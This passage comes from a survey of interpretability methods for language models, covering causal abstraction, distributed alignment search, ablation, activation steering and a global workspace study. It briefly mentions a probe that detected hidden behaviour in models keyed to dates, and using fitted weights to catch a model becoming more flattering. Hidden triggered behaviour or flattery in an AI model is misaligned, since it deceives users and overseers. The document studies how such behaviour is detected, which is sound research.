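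Such a chain remembers where it began. If it starts at 3 heads out of 10, it has a 30% chance of ending at all heads, and if it starts at 7, a 70% chance. A Bayesian learner's chain ends in the same distribution from any reasonable start. Cui and Yu therefore varied the starting value for six models:

| Model | Result on the coin task |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Depended on the start, as copying predicts |
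| GPT-4o | Ended at all heads, because it avoided predicting none |
| Gemma 2 2B | Tended to avoid all heads |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku | Independent of the start; centred on 50% heads |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Independent of the start; mostly low proportions |

On the lifespan task, the chains of all six models converged regardless of their starting values. The six did not include GPT-4, so its apparent belief in one-sided coins is now doubtful but not refuted. Zhu and Griffiths started their coin chains at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and comparing where those three groups of chains ended would help settle whether GPT-4 has this belief.

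Independence from the starting value is weaker evidence that a model is sampling than Cui and Yu take it to be, because a learner that always reports its best estimate can show it too. Suppose such a learner considers every proportion of heads equally likely beforehand and uses the add-one rule. Its chain stops depending on the starting value, but it settles into a distribution in which an estimate of 50% is about four times as common as the lowest or the highest possible estimate. An investigator who assumed the learner was sampling would conclude that it expects roughly fair coins, even though its prior is flat. The two Claude models' answers had a similar shape, and this test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

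Asking the same question repeatedly would help show whether a learner samples from its posterior or always reports its best estimate. After 5 heads in 10 flips, a learner with a flat prior that samples should give estimates of the coin's chance of heads with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, while one that reports its best estimate would hardly vary. *AutoElicit* (2024) raises the related question of whether the prior a model states is the one it uses for predictions. Its method tells the model what type of equation to assume, has it make predictions, and then recovers the hidden parameters from those predictions. Large errors in the recovery step indicate that the model isn't using that type of equation.

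### Goals or a summary of answers

An inferred weight depends on which goals the investigator put in the model. Yoon and colleagues fitted several versions of the model to the same human answers. For speakers told to be both informative and kind, the weights were as follows.

| Goals in the model | Informing | Kindness | Appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Informing and kindness | 0.54 | 0.46 | – |
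| Informing and appearances | 0.64 | – | 0.36 |

The weight on kindness is nearly half or about a tenth, depending on whether the model includes concern for appearances as a goal. Yoon and colleagues have good statistical grounds for preferring the model in the first row, but only over other combinations of the goals they considered. Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that other goals may describe language models better. They connect their work to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. But the answers alone don't show that the weights are the reward that training instilled, since a system with a learned habit of choosing mild words could give the same answers without weighing anything.

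Adding a sentence of instruction also changes the weights, so they describe a model under a particular prompt rather than a fixed trait. They can still serve as a summary. For example, a shift in the weights, whatever their cause, can give a developer some evidence about whether a new training run has made a model more flattering, provided that the scale and the remarks stay the same.

Before calling a weight a goal, an investigator would need evidence that it carries over to situations unlike those used to estimate it. A system that aims to spare people's feelings should find other ways to do so when its usual phrases are unavailable, and should stop softening its words when the truth is already kind. In the free-text results, the language models kept hedging even when the work was good, which is evidence against this goal being the whole explanation. A habit of cautious wording explains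 the hedging more simply.

Inferred priors can also be tested by using them to predict new answers. Zhu and Griffiths ran a version of this test, using GPT-4's recovered prior about how strongly causes produce their effects to predict its causal judgments with different sample sizes. For causes that promote an effect, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's answers at 0.86, against 0.85 for a flat prior, which assumes no prior knowledge. For causes that prevent an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, although the flat prior had a slightly smaller average error. The recovered prior therefore predicted GPT-4's answers to new questions, but only a little better than the flat prior did.

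## Intervening inside the network

A fitted learning rate or goal weight summarises a system's answers. To find out whether a network calculates such a quantity, researchers have to examine its activations and change them. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brains. They can record from a brain cell and find that it fires when an animal sees food, but the animal might behave the same way without that cell. To test for causes, they study what people and animals can no longer do after a lesion (damage to one part of the brain). They also use optogenetics, which makes chosen cells respond to light so that an experimenter can switch them on or off.

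### Probing, removing and replacing

The counterpart of recording in a neural network is a probe, a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from the network's activations. The classifier that detected hidden behaviour in the models with the two dates was a probe. If a probe succeeds, the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output.

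Ablation is the counterpart of a lesion. Researchers set a component's output to zero or to its average and see which abilities suffer. If an ability suffers, the network relied on that component for it, at least in part, but the result doesn't show how the component contributes. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about research methods, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage and finds that those with display problems all have a damaged video card. She can conclude that the display needs the card, but she still doesn't know how a computer works.

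The classic warning about such experiments is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied popular neuroscience methods to a microprocessor that engineers understand at every level. The researchers disabled the processor's transistors one at a time and tested whether it could still run each of three video games, including Donkey Kong. Some transistors were necessary for only one of the games. Transistors are switches that take part in basic operations such as addition, and none is specific to Donkey Kong, but a neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might have concluded that it had cells specialised for that game. The apparent specialisation depended on which three games the researchers chose.

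Replacing activations gives more information than removing them. In activation patching, researchers store a component's activations while the model processes one prompt and insert them while it processes another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". If one component's activations from this prompt make the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris" too, that component carries information that matters for recalling the city, but the researcher can't yet tell whether that information is the city, the country or the landmark's name.

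### Comparing a network with an algorithm

Causal abstraction tests the more detailed claim that the network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues write down an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour, propose which activations correspond to each of the algorithm's intermediate results, and test this mapping with interchange interventions.

In an interchange intervention, the network processes a "base" input, but the activations at a chosen place L come from its run on a "source" input. The researcher makes the matching change to the algorithm by giving an intermediate result S the value it has for the source. If L really does the work of S, then

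network(base, with L from the source) = algorithm(base, with S from the source)

for every pair of inputs. Trained networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of interventions for which the two sides agree. Ordinary accuracy is the special case in which base and source are the same input.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher suspects that it computes a + b first and stores the result at a certain place. The researcher runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but replaces the value at that place with the one from a run on a source input, (4, 5, 7). If the place holds a + b, the swap brings in 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If it holds b + c, the swap brings in 12, and the network should answer 1 + 12 = 13. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both hypotheses give 12, so that pair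 of inputs can't distinguish them. The table lists other possibilities.

| What the place holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 7) | Source (4, 6, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 13 | 15 |
| a + c | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| The finished total | 15 | 16 | 18 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Only the last source distinguishes all five. Geiger and colleagues call a pair "impactful" if the swap should change the output, and they focus on these pairs because a swap that should change nothing is an easy test to pass. The pair with (4, 5, 6) is impactful, since the swap should change the answer from 6 to 12, but it doesn't distinguish the first three rows. A researcher therefore has to choose pairs with the rival algorithms in mind, as in a behavioural experiment.

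Geiger and colleagues' main study used BERT, a language model from 2018, which they trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained awkward combinations of words such as "every", "no" and "not every". BERT got 88.5% right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46.3%. The proposed algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. The researchers took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, made the swap for every ordered pair of them, a million in all, and looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For nearly all of the algorithm's intermediate results, they found sizeable groups for BERT and much smaller ones for the LSTM.

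The algorithm is bound to fit a group that was selected for fitting it, so the difference between the two networks is better evidence than the size of either group. The researchers also probed for the relation between two noun phrases and found it at nearly every place they looked, but interchange interventions identified only a few places where that information affected the answer.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) develops the theory further and shows that any mapping of this kind amounts to three simplifications: ignoring some of the network's units, treating groups of the others as single variables, and treating many different activation values as one value of a variable. Its example is a task with four shapes, in which the answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. Geiger and colleagues set the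 weights of a small network by hand so that it would compare each pair first. With three possible shapes, there are 81 inputs, 6,561 ways to combine a base with one source, and 531,441 ways to combine it with two. The network gave the predicted answer every time. This is a useful check that the method recognises an algorithm when one is present, although language models don't have hand-set weights.

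### Variables spread over many units

A trained network may not keep one intermediate result in one set of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, p and q, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its two internal units mix the inputs:

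h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q and h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q.

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For p = 0 and q = 1, h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, so the sum is 0.60 and the answer is "false". The intervention replaces h₁, the first unit's value, with its value for the source input p = 1, q = 1, which is also 0.60. If the first unit stood for p, the network should now answer "true", but the new sum is 1.54, so it still answers "false".

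The network does represent p and q separately, as hypothesised, and only the choice of units was wrong. The quantity 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, apart from rounding. Swapping that quantity instead of the first unit turns the base into (1, 1), and the network outputs "true". This is equivalent to rotating the activations by 20 degrees before the swap and rotating them back afterwards.

Distributed alignment search, or DAS, finds such rotations automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's answers with the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, much as training adjusts weights. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. On a network that had learned the task with two pairs, DAS found a mapping with 100% interchange accuracy.

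In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) extended DAS to also learn how many coordinates each variable needs, and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model had to say "yes" only if an amount lay between two prices, such as $3.50 between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would each solve the task.

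| Proposed algorithm | Best interchange accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the amount is above the lower limit, then finish the task | 0.85 or higher | about 0.50 |
| Check each limit separately, then combine the results | 0.85 or higher | about 0.50 |
| Find the midpoint and measure the distance from it | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Treat the two limits as a single interval | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

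A swap can test the first algorithm. Suppose the base contains an amount within its limits, and the source contains an amount below its own lower limit. If Alpaca uses this algorithm, moving the "above the lower limit" result from source to base should change the answer from "yes" to "no". Accuracy for the first two algorithms was high at certain layers and words and close to chance elsewhere. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca checks the limits, and report that the mapping held up when they changed the inputs and instructions.

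The comparison between algorithms is the most convincing part. A wrong algorithm still scored 0.72 because many of its predictions match those of a right one, so a high accuracy for a single algorithm would mean much less without others to compare it with. The random rotation is a weaker safeguard. The learned rotation has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, and a random one can't show how well a search over that many numbers could do in a network that doesn't follow the algorithm. Running the same search on an untrained network would show this.

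### Components that take over

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant, because other components may take over its function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports this in experiments on recalling facts. Disabling one attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) increased the effect of another, which partly made up for the loss.

Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and the rest of the network adds 5. When a researcher removes the component, a previously inactive backup adds 2. The score falls from 8 to 7, so the component seems to be worth 1 point although it was contributing 3.

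Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads, the subunits of attention layers, from models of several families and sizes. In all of them, the rest of the network compensated for the loss to some degree. The compensation was generally incomplete, but it varied a great deal between prompts and on some exceeded the original loss. One cause was the final normalisation step, which rescales the activations before the output. If removing a head makes the activations smaller overall, this step scales up everything that remains, so some compensation can occur without a backup component.

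The remedy is to measure both quantities. The 1-point drop measures how much worse the model does without the component, which matters to someone who wants to delete a dangerous ability. The 3-point contribution measures what the component was doing in the intact model. Both numbers are valid, but ranking components by the drop gives a distorted picture of how the network normally works.

### Activations the network never produces

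Swapping part of a network's activations can also put it in a state that no input would cause. For example, if two units are always both 0 or both 1, replacing only the first unit's value can set them to 1 and 0. This combination never occurred in training, so the network's response to it may not show how it normally behaves.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that such departures are common across many intervention methods. Some experiments also multiply the strength of a signal by up to 15, which makes the network even less likely to reach the same state unaided. The swap is harmless if the difference between 1, 0 and 1, 1 does not affect later layers, but it is seriously misleading if the odd combination sets off a process that ordinary inputs never start.

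Researchers can try to screen for the second case. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during reinforcement learning, records a component's activations on ordinary inputs and calculates their mean μ and covariance Σ (how much they vary, separately and together). It then measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √[(a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)].

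By default, the library flags any patch with D above 2. It labels a flagged patch harmless if the patch changes the result by less than a tenth of the original difference between the two inputs, and "pernicious" otherwise.

Both steps are crude. For a component with a single number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, and 2 is a sensible limit. But D grows with the number of values. If activations follow the normal distribution that the library assumes, a typical activation with 64 values has a D of about 8, so a limit of 2 would flag nearly everything. The second step treats a large effect as suspicious, but intervening on the right component would also produce a large effect. A flag is a reason to repeat the experiment with other source inputs, but not enough to reject the result.

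### A direction that only seems to carry the information

Makelov and colleagues identified a more specific problem with searches for a meaningful direction in the activations. Patching from prompt A into prompt B along a direction v gives

patched B = B + (p_A − p_B) × v,

where p_A and p_B measure how far each prompt's activations extend along v. The patch will change the answer if v differs between the prompts and if later parts of the network respond to v. The trouble is that v can get these two properties from two unrelated sources.

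Suppose a component has two numbers. The first is 2 for prompt A and 0 for prompt B, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second could change the answer, but it is 0 for both prompts. Patching either number alone therefore has no effect on the answer. Patching from A into B along the diagonal between them gives (0, 0) + (1, 1) = (1, 1). This changes the second number from 0 to 1, which may change the answer, although the component played no part in distinguishing the two prompts. A search such as DAS, which looks for any direction that produces the right answers, could easily select this diagonal.

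Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a standard test sentence: "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana". They used DAS to find a direction that seemed to carry the position of the names. This direction was in a layer that, according to earlier, more detailed work, contributes almost nothing to this task. They argue that such directions probably exist in many layers. The same mechanism would explain why researchers can change a fact a model recalls by editing weights where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

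Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches. The two groups disagree less about what researchers should do. Makelov and colleagues also used DAS to find a direction that carried the position of the names, and confirmed it with separate experiments on the mechanism. In the example with two numbers, a researcher could expose the false direction by removing the part that has no effect on later computation and patching along what is left. If the patch no longer has an effect, the direction depended on a signal the network doesn't use.

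### Several algorithms that pass the same tests

Even if an algorithm passes every test, other algorithms may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) showed that researchers can match many different algorithms to the same network, according to the summary in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025).

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. In the task with two pairs of shapes, one algorithm records whether each pair is equal and another whether each pair is different. They predict the same result for every swap, so no interchange intervention could distinguish them, but no one would learn anything from doing so. Alpaca's two successful algorithms are also compatible, since one is a less detailed version of the other.

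Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether replacing one word with another preserves the truth of a sentence, as when "dog" becomes "mammal". DAS found a place in the network that matched the relation between the two words with 100% interchange accuracy, but closer analysis showed that this place stored the identities of the two words and that the model had not yet computed their relation. Swapping the whole place can't reveal this, because it moves both words and their relation together, but swapping only one word can. If the place stores "dog" and "mammal", replacing only "dog" with "oak" should stop the model from judging that the first word implies the second. In the task with two pairs, the researchers could not break the stored relations down in this way, which is much better evidence that the network had computed them.

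Perfect accuracy is compatible with two quite different accounts of when the network performs the computation. More interventions can rule out some rival accounts, but only those that someone has thought of. That is enough for many purposes. A researcher who wants to know whether a model checks a price limit, for example, doesn't need to rule out every possible algorithm.

### When any algorithm will fit

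Rotations are a restricted kind of mapping, because each rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of the original activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, one can map nearly any network to any algorithm that solves the same task. Their proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
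- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
- Some setting of each layer's activations will produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If every input produces distinct activations, an unrestricted mapping can use them to identify which base and source inputs the experimenter used. It can then look up the algorithm's answer for that pair and set the activations to values that make the network output it. Because the mapping supplies the answer, the network only has to contain enough information to identify its input.

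Sutter and colleagues then showed that ordinary training can find mappings of this kind. On the task with two pairs, they got over 80% interchange accuracy from a network with random weights. They also tested models with 31 to 410 million parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models, on the sentences about who gave what to whom. Flexible mappings reached 100% on untrained models, which can't do the task. The mappings also fitted the two smallest trained models, which never learned the task, although less well. These experiments go further than the proof, which assumes a network that solves the task.

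Flexible mappings also erased differences between layers. On the task with two pairs, accuracy with rotations was high in the first two layers and much lower in the third, but with flexible mappings it was nearly perfect in all three. Any claim about where a network stores a variable therefore depends on the kind of mapping the researcher allowed.

One reply is to allow only rotations and other linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear mappings rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument, and the linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the model itself. The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers have found non-linear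 storage in small networks trained to repeat sequences, but know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that requires it. Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear storage is stronger. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since both papers cite work by Engels and colleagues on features that need several dimensions at once, which *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* counts as linear and Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear.

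A better reply is to test the mapping on new material. Sutter and colleagues found the mapping using one set of names and tested it on another, where its accuracy was low. This failure is expected if the mapping works as a lookup table, but not if it has found how the model represents the order of the names. However, their other mappings worked on new combinations of familiar inputs, so a standard held-out test is not strict enough. The new inputs have to differ in a way that the proposed algorithm ignores. For Alpaca, the test might use amounts in another currency or different wording for the limits.

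### Strong signals and benchmark scores

Researchers who don't start from an algorithm often look for the strongest patterns in the activations, or compare how similar the activations are for different inputs. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues showed that this can mislead. They trained networks to compute several features of their inputs, and found that simpler or earlier-learned features accounted for much more of the variation in the activations, even though the networks computed the other features just as accurately. A signal's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance for the output. The earlier finding that one vision model uses shared codes for colour and shape is open to this objection because it came from comparing similarities. Interchange interventions are less vulnerable because they measure the effect on behaviour, and swapping even a weak signal will change the answer if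 the network relies on it.

Benchmark results are consistent with this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods for finding variables in language models on four tasks and five models. DAS, which searches for the variables of an algorithm specified in advance, did best. Sparse autoencoders, a popular method that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features without information about the task, did no better than single units. One reason may be that their training rewards reproducing strong signals, though the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

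A competition on the same benchmark later that year complicates the case for linear mappings. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components located variables substantially better than earlier methods. Perhaps language models store some variables non-linearly and linear searches missed them. But the benchmark scores a method by swapping the variable it found and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted, and Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores of this kind from models with random weights. Running the winning methods on untrained copies of the same models would show how much of the improvement comes from the mapping alone.

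## Joining a behavioural model to internal interventions

A model fitted to a system's answers can predict further answers, but it doesn't show what to change inside the system. Researchers can change an answer by swapping activations, though a list of successful swaps doesn't predict how the system will behave in general. Budding and Zednik (2024), in *Does Explainable AI Need Cognitive Models?*, argue that we can trust an AI system only if we can both predict its behaviour and intervene on it. For example, a bank has to predict whether its credit-scoring system will treat women and men equally, and a car maker whose vision system misses cyclists has to know what to change.

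In their view, most methods offer only half of this. LIME makes small changes to a single input and fits a linear formula to the changes in the output. It might indicate that pointy ears made an image classifier answer "cat", but the classifier may contain no representation of pointy ears to intervene on. Feature optimisation picks a unit inside the classifier and searches for the artificial image that activates it most strongly. It might find a unit that responds to pointy ears, but that unit may not affect the answer "cat", and studying one unit reveals little about how the whole classifier handles real photographs.

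Budding and Zednik recommend cognitive models because both behaviour and the system's internal causes constrain them. Cognitive scientists sometimes borrow a candidate model from engineering, supposing that an algorithm that solves a similar problem also describes the mind. Budding and Zednik see this strategy in causal abstraction. Cognitive scientists also split an ability into simpler ones until they can match each to a physical part, a strategy Budding and Zednik see in research on induction heads. Researchers found the heads in a tiny network, then showed that removing them from a larger one reduced in-context learning.

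Causal abstraction meets their demand in principle, because the algorithm has to match the network's answers both on ordinary inputs and after interchange interventions. But the studies in the previous section mostly tested algorithms that solve the task perfectly, while a good cognitive model also predicts errors and how often they occur. For example, an algorithm that checks whether a price lies between two limits always answers correctly, so it can't predict which 15% of the questions Alpaca got wrong. Matching the network's internals can also show very little, since a flexible enough mapping will fit almost any algorithm. Budding and Zednik themselves doubt that the method will scale, because a task as broad as next-word prediction has too many candidate algorithms. Causal abstraction can therefore test the link between a cognitive model and a network, but researchers still have to find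 a model that predicts behaviour well.

### Examples as evidence, steering as a change of prior

Activation steering and examples in a prompt can both change what a language model does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025, revised in March 2026) describes both with one formula.

One of their tasks used sentences from financial news with the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative" switched around. A model given these examples has to infer whether the labels have new meanings (c) or their usual ones (c′). As in the analysis of training, the log odds of c against c′ are the log prior odds plus the evidence, which here comes from the examples in the prompt. Every example fits c and contradicts c′, so for an ideal learner the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Language models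 make less use of each further example, and their improvement roughly follows a power law. The correction Wurgaft and colleagues derived for training steps therefore applies here too, and the evidence becomes γN^(1−α).

To steer the model, the researchers calculate its average activations on text that fits c and subtract the average on text that fits c′. The result is a direction d, which they multiply by a strength m and add to the activations v at one layer. They assume that the network represents its belief linearly, so that the log odds are a weighted sum of the activations, w·v, plus a constant. Replacing v with v + m d then changes the log odds by m(w·d). The quantity w·d, which they call a, is the same for every prompt. Steering thus shifts the belief by a fixed amount whatever the evidence, as a change of prior would. With b for the log prior odds without steering, the whole formula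 is

log odds = a m + b + γN^(1−α), and P(c | prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)).

The behaviour switches when the log odds are zero. If a m + b is negative, this happens at

N* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the switch comes at 36 examples without steering, at 16 with m = 1 and at 64 with m = −1. The table shows the probability of the new behaviour.

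| Examples in the prompt | m = −1 | No steering | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The same steering raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points when the prompt has no examples, but by 38 points when it has 36. Someone who tested it only on prompts without examples would conclude that it hardly works.

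### How well the formula predicts

In most of the tests, a model had to answer whether a given statement was something it would say. The examples in the prompt showed how someone with a certain trait or outlook would answer such questions. The matching answer was "yes" for half the statements and "no" for the other half, so a general push towards "yes" would have cancelled out. Bigelow and colleagues used up to 128 examples and 33 steering strengths, and averaged the model's answer probabilities over 100 random sets of examples for each combination of example count and steering strength. They fitted a, b, γ and α separately for each model and trait, using 725 averages each time.

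The models rarely profess the five main traits and outlooks by default. On steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, and its predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones. The two correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, needed only a few examples to switch, and the formula still predicted its behaviour well, with a correlation of 0.98.

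The formula also worked for harmless traits that models readily claim to have, such as an interest in science. These traits should differ mainly in having a higher b. The correlation for them was lower, at 0.87, perhaps because behaviour that starts near its maximum leaves less variation to predict. The correlation was 0.96 on the relabelled sentences, although this task had three possible answers and the model needed many more examples than for the traits.

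These high correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The researchers left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time, and most strengths were only 0.1 apart, so the formula mainly had to fill small gaps in a smooth surface. A harder test would estimate b, γ and α from unsteered answers, estimate a from steered answers to prompts without examples, and then predict the answers for all combinations of steering and examples. It would also help to compare the formula with a rival in which steering makes each example count for more. Steering would then have no effect without examples, and its effect on the log odds would grow with the number of examples.

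The average would be a smooth curve even if each set of examples made the model switch abruptly, as long as the switches came at different points. We therefore can't tell from the formula whether the model changes its belief gradually in any single conversation.

Steering follows the formula only within limits. For Llama 3.1 8B, the useful range of m was −3 to 3 for some traits and −1.5 to 1.5 for others. Stronger steering moved the answers towards 50:50 even after many examples, while the formula predicts near certainty. One small model, Phi-4-mini, showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it may represent belief non-linearly or that their method may have failed to find the right direction. They also considered only two hypotheses at a time and only one way of constructing the direction.

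This equation comes closer to what Budding and Zednik ask for than a learning rate or a goal weight does, because it covers both the answers and an intervention on the activations. But it specifies only how strongly to steer. The researchers found where to steer by trying different layers, and only one or a few worked in each model. They don't explain how the network adds up the evidence from the examples.

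### Looking for a prediction error

A reinforcement-learning model specifies the quantities a system would have to calculate if it really learned that way. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for one of these quantities, the prediction error, in Llama 3 70B.

Their main task has two steps. The model first goes left or right, which earns nothing but leads to one of two places, and there it chooses again and gets a reward. The Rescorla-Wagner rule would undervalue a good first step because no reward follows immediately. Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning, adds the value of what comes next:

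prediction error = reward + g × (best value available next) − (value of the choice),

where g, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose going left has a value of 0.5 and leads to a place whose best option is worth 0.9. With g = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31, so the value of going left rises. Under Rescorla-Wagner (g = 0) the error is −0.5, and the value falls. (These numbers are invented.)

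Llama played 100 games of 30 rounds each and often found the best route, while the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. Q-learning fitted the larger model's choices better than Q-learning with g = 0 (log-likelihoods of −2,729 and −2,864). A third model, which simply repeated frequent choices, scored −5,745, worse than chance. A repetition model with an adjustable strength could have matched chance by setting that strength to zero, so the one tested was probably too rigid for a fair comparison. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to Q-learning.

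They then trained sparse autoencoders to split the activations of each of Llama's 80 layers into features. The training data included games in which the rewards or the routes changed partway, since such surprises produce large prediction errors. The best match was a feature in layer 34, which had a correlation of 0.58 with the Q-learning model's prediction error, or about a third of the variance. This correlation is probably somewhat inflated because it is the highest among many features.

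The intervention provides better evidence. Switching off this feature made Llama play worse and choose less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the prediction error did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. Holding the matching feature at −10, instead of switching it off, made features in later layers track both values and prediction errors less closely.

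Two further tasks gave similar results. In one, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a small grid, and switching off four matching features in different layers reduced its accuracy much more than switching off four control features. In the other, it learned which items tend to follow one another in a sequence without rewards. Removing one feature lowered its accuracy from 24.3%, close to the best possible for such a random sequence, to 18.9%.

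Llama therefore seems to rely on something related to prediction errors, but these experiments don't establish that the feature works as a prediction error. The least correlated feature is a weak control because it may hardly have been active. A better control would be a feature that is equally active and responds to rewards or surprises in general. Increasing the feature's activation after a disappointing outcome would also be more informative than switching it off, since a Q-learner that received this false signal would be more likely to choose the same option next time. Demircan and colleagues studied a single language model with features they trained for each task, and they don't know how Llama calculates the signal.

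### A theory of consciousness as a description of a network

Some useful theories from cognitive science are stated in words rather than equations. One example is global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. It holds that the brain consists of many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly without awareness. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which makes it available to all of these processes. People can then talk about it, reason with it and use it for new purposes.

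Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether this describes how Anthropic's Claude models are organised, mainly using Claude Sonnet 4.5. To identify what the model can put into words, they measured how a small change in the activations at each layer affects the model's present and later output, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gave them a direction in the activations for every token in the vocabulary. The part of the activations that a few of these directions can reproduce, which they call the "J-space", never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

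The main intervention swaps two concepts. If the activations contain 3 units of the "spider" direction and none of "ant", the swap leaves 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider", and changes nothing else. Unlike an interchange intervention, it doesn't need activations from a second input. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude normally answers 8, but after this swap it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the "spider" direction didn't work only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

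A small bandit experiment connects this method with the choice models described earlier. Researchers told the model that its last choice had made it either happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat or switch. The J-space contained words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one, and swapping these words reversed the model's choice in both cases. A behavioural analyst would call the original pattern win-stay, lose-shift, but here the researchers could also identify and change the decision before the model made its choice.

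Global workspace theory also predicts that many different processes can use the same piece of information. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with a swap of "France" for "China", which changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, however, the same kind of swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. Most failures came when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, so either the model represents such concepts elsewhere or the method doesn't capture them well.

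An experiment on 90 questions gives stronger evidence that the J-space matters more than other activations. Gurnee and colleagues constructed a direction for each question's intermediate concept without using the J-space, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically carried only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's J-space values fixed. Most of the outside part's effect therefore seems to pass through the J-space.

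### Flexible and automatic tasks

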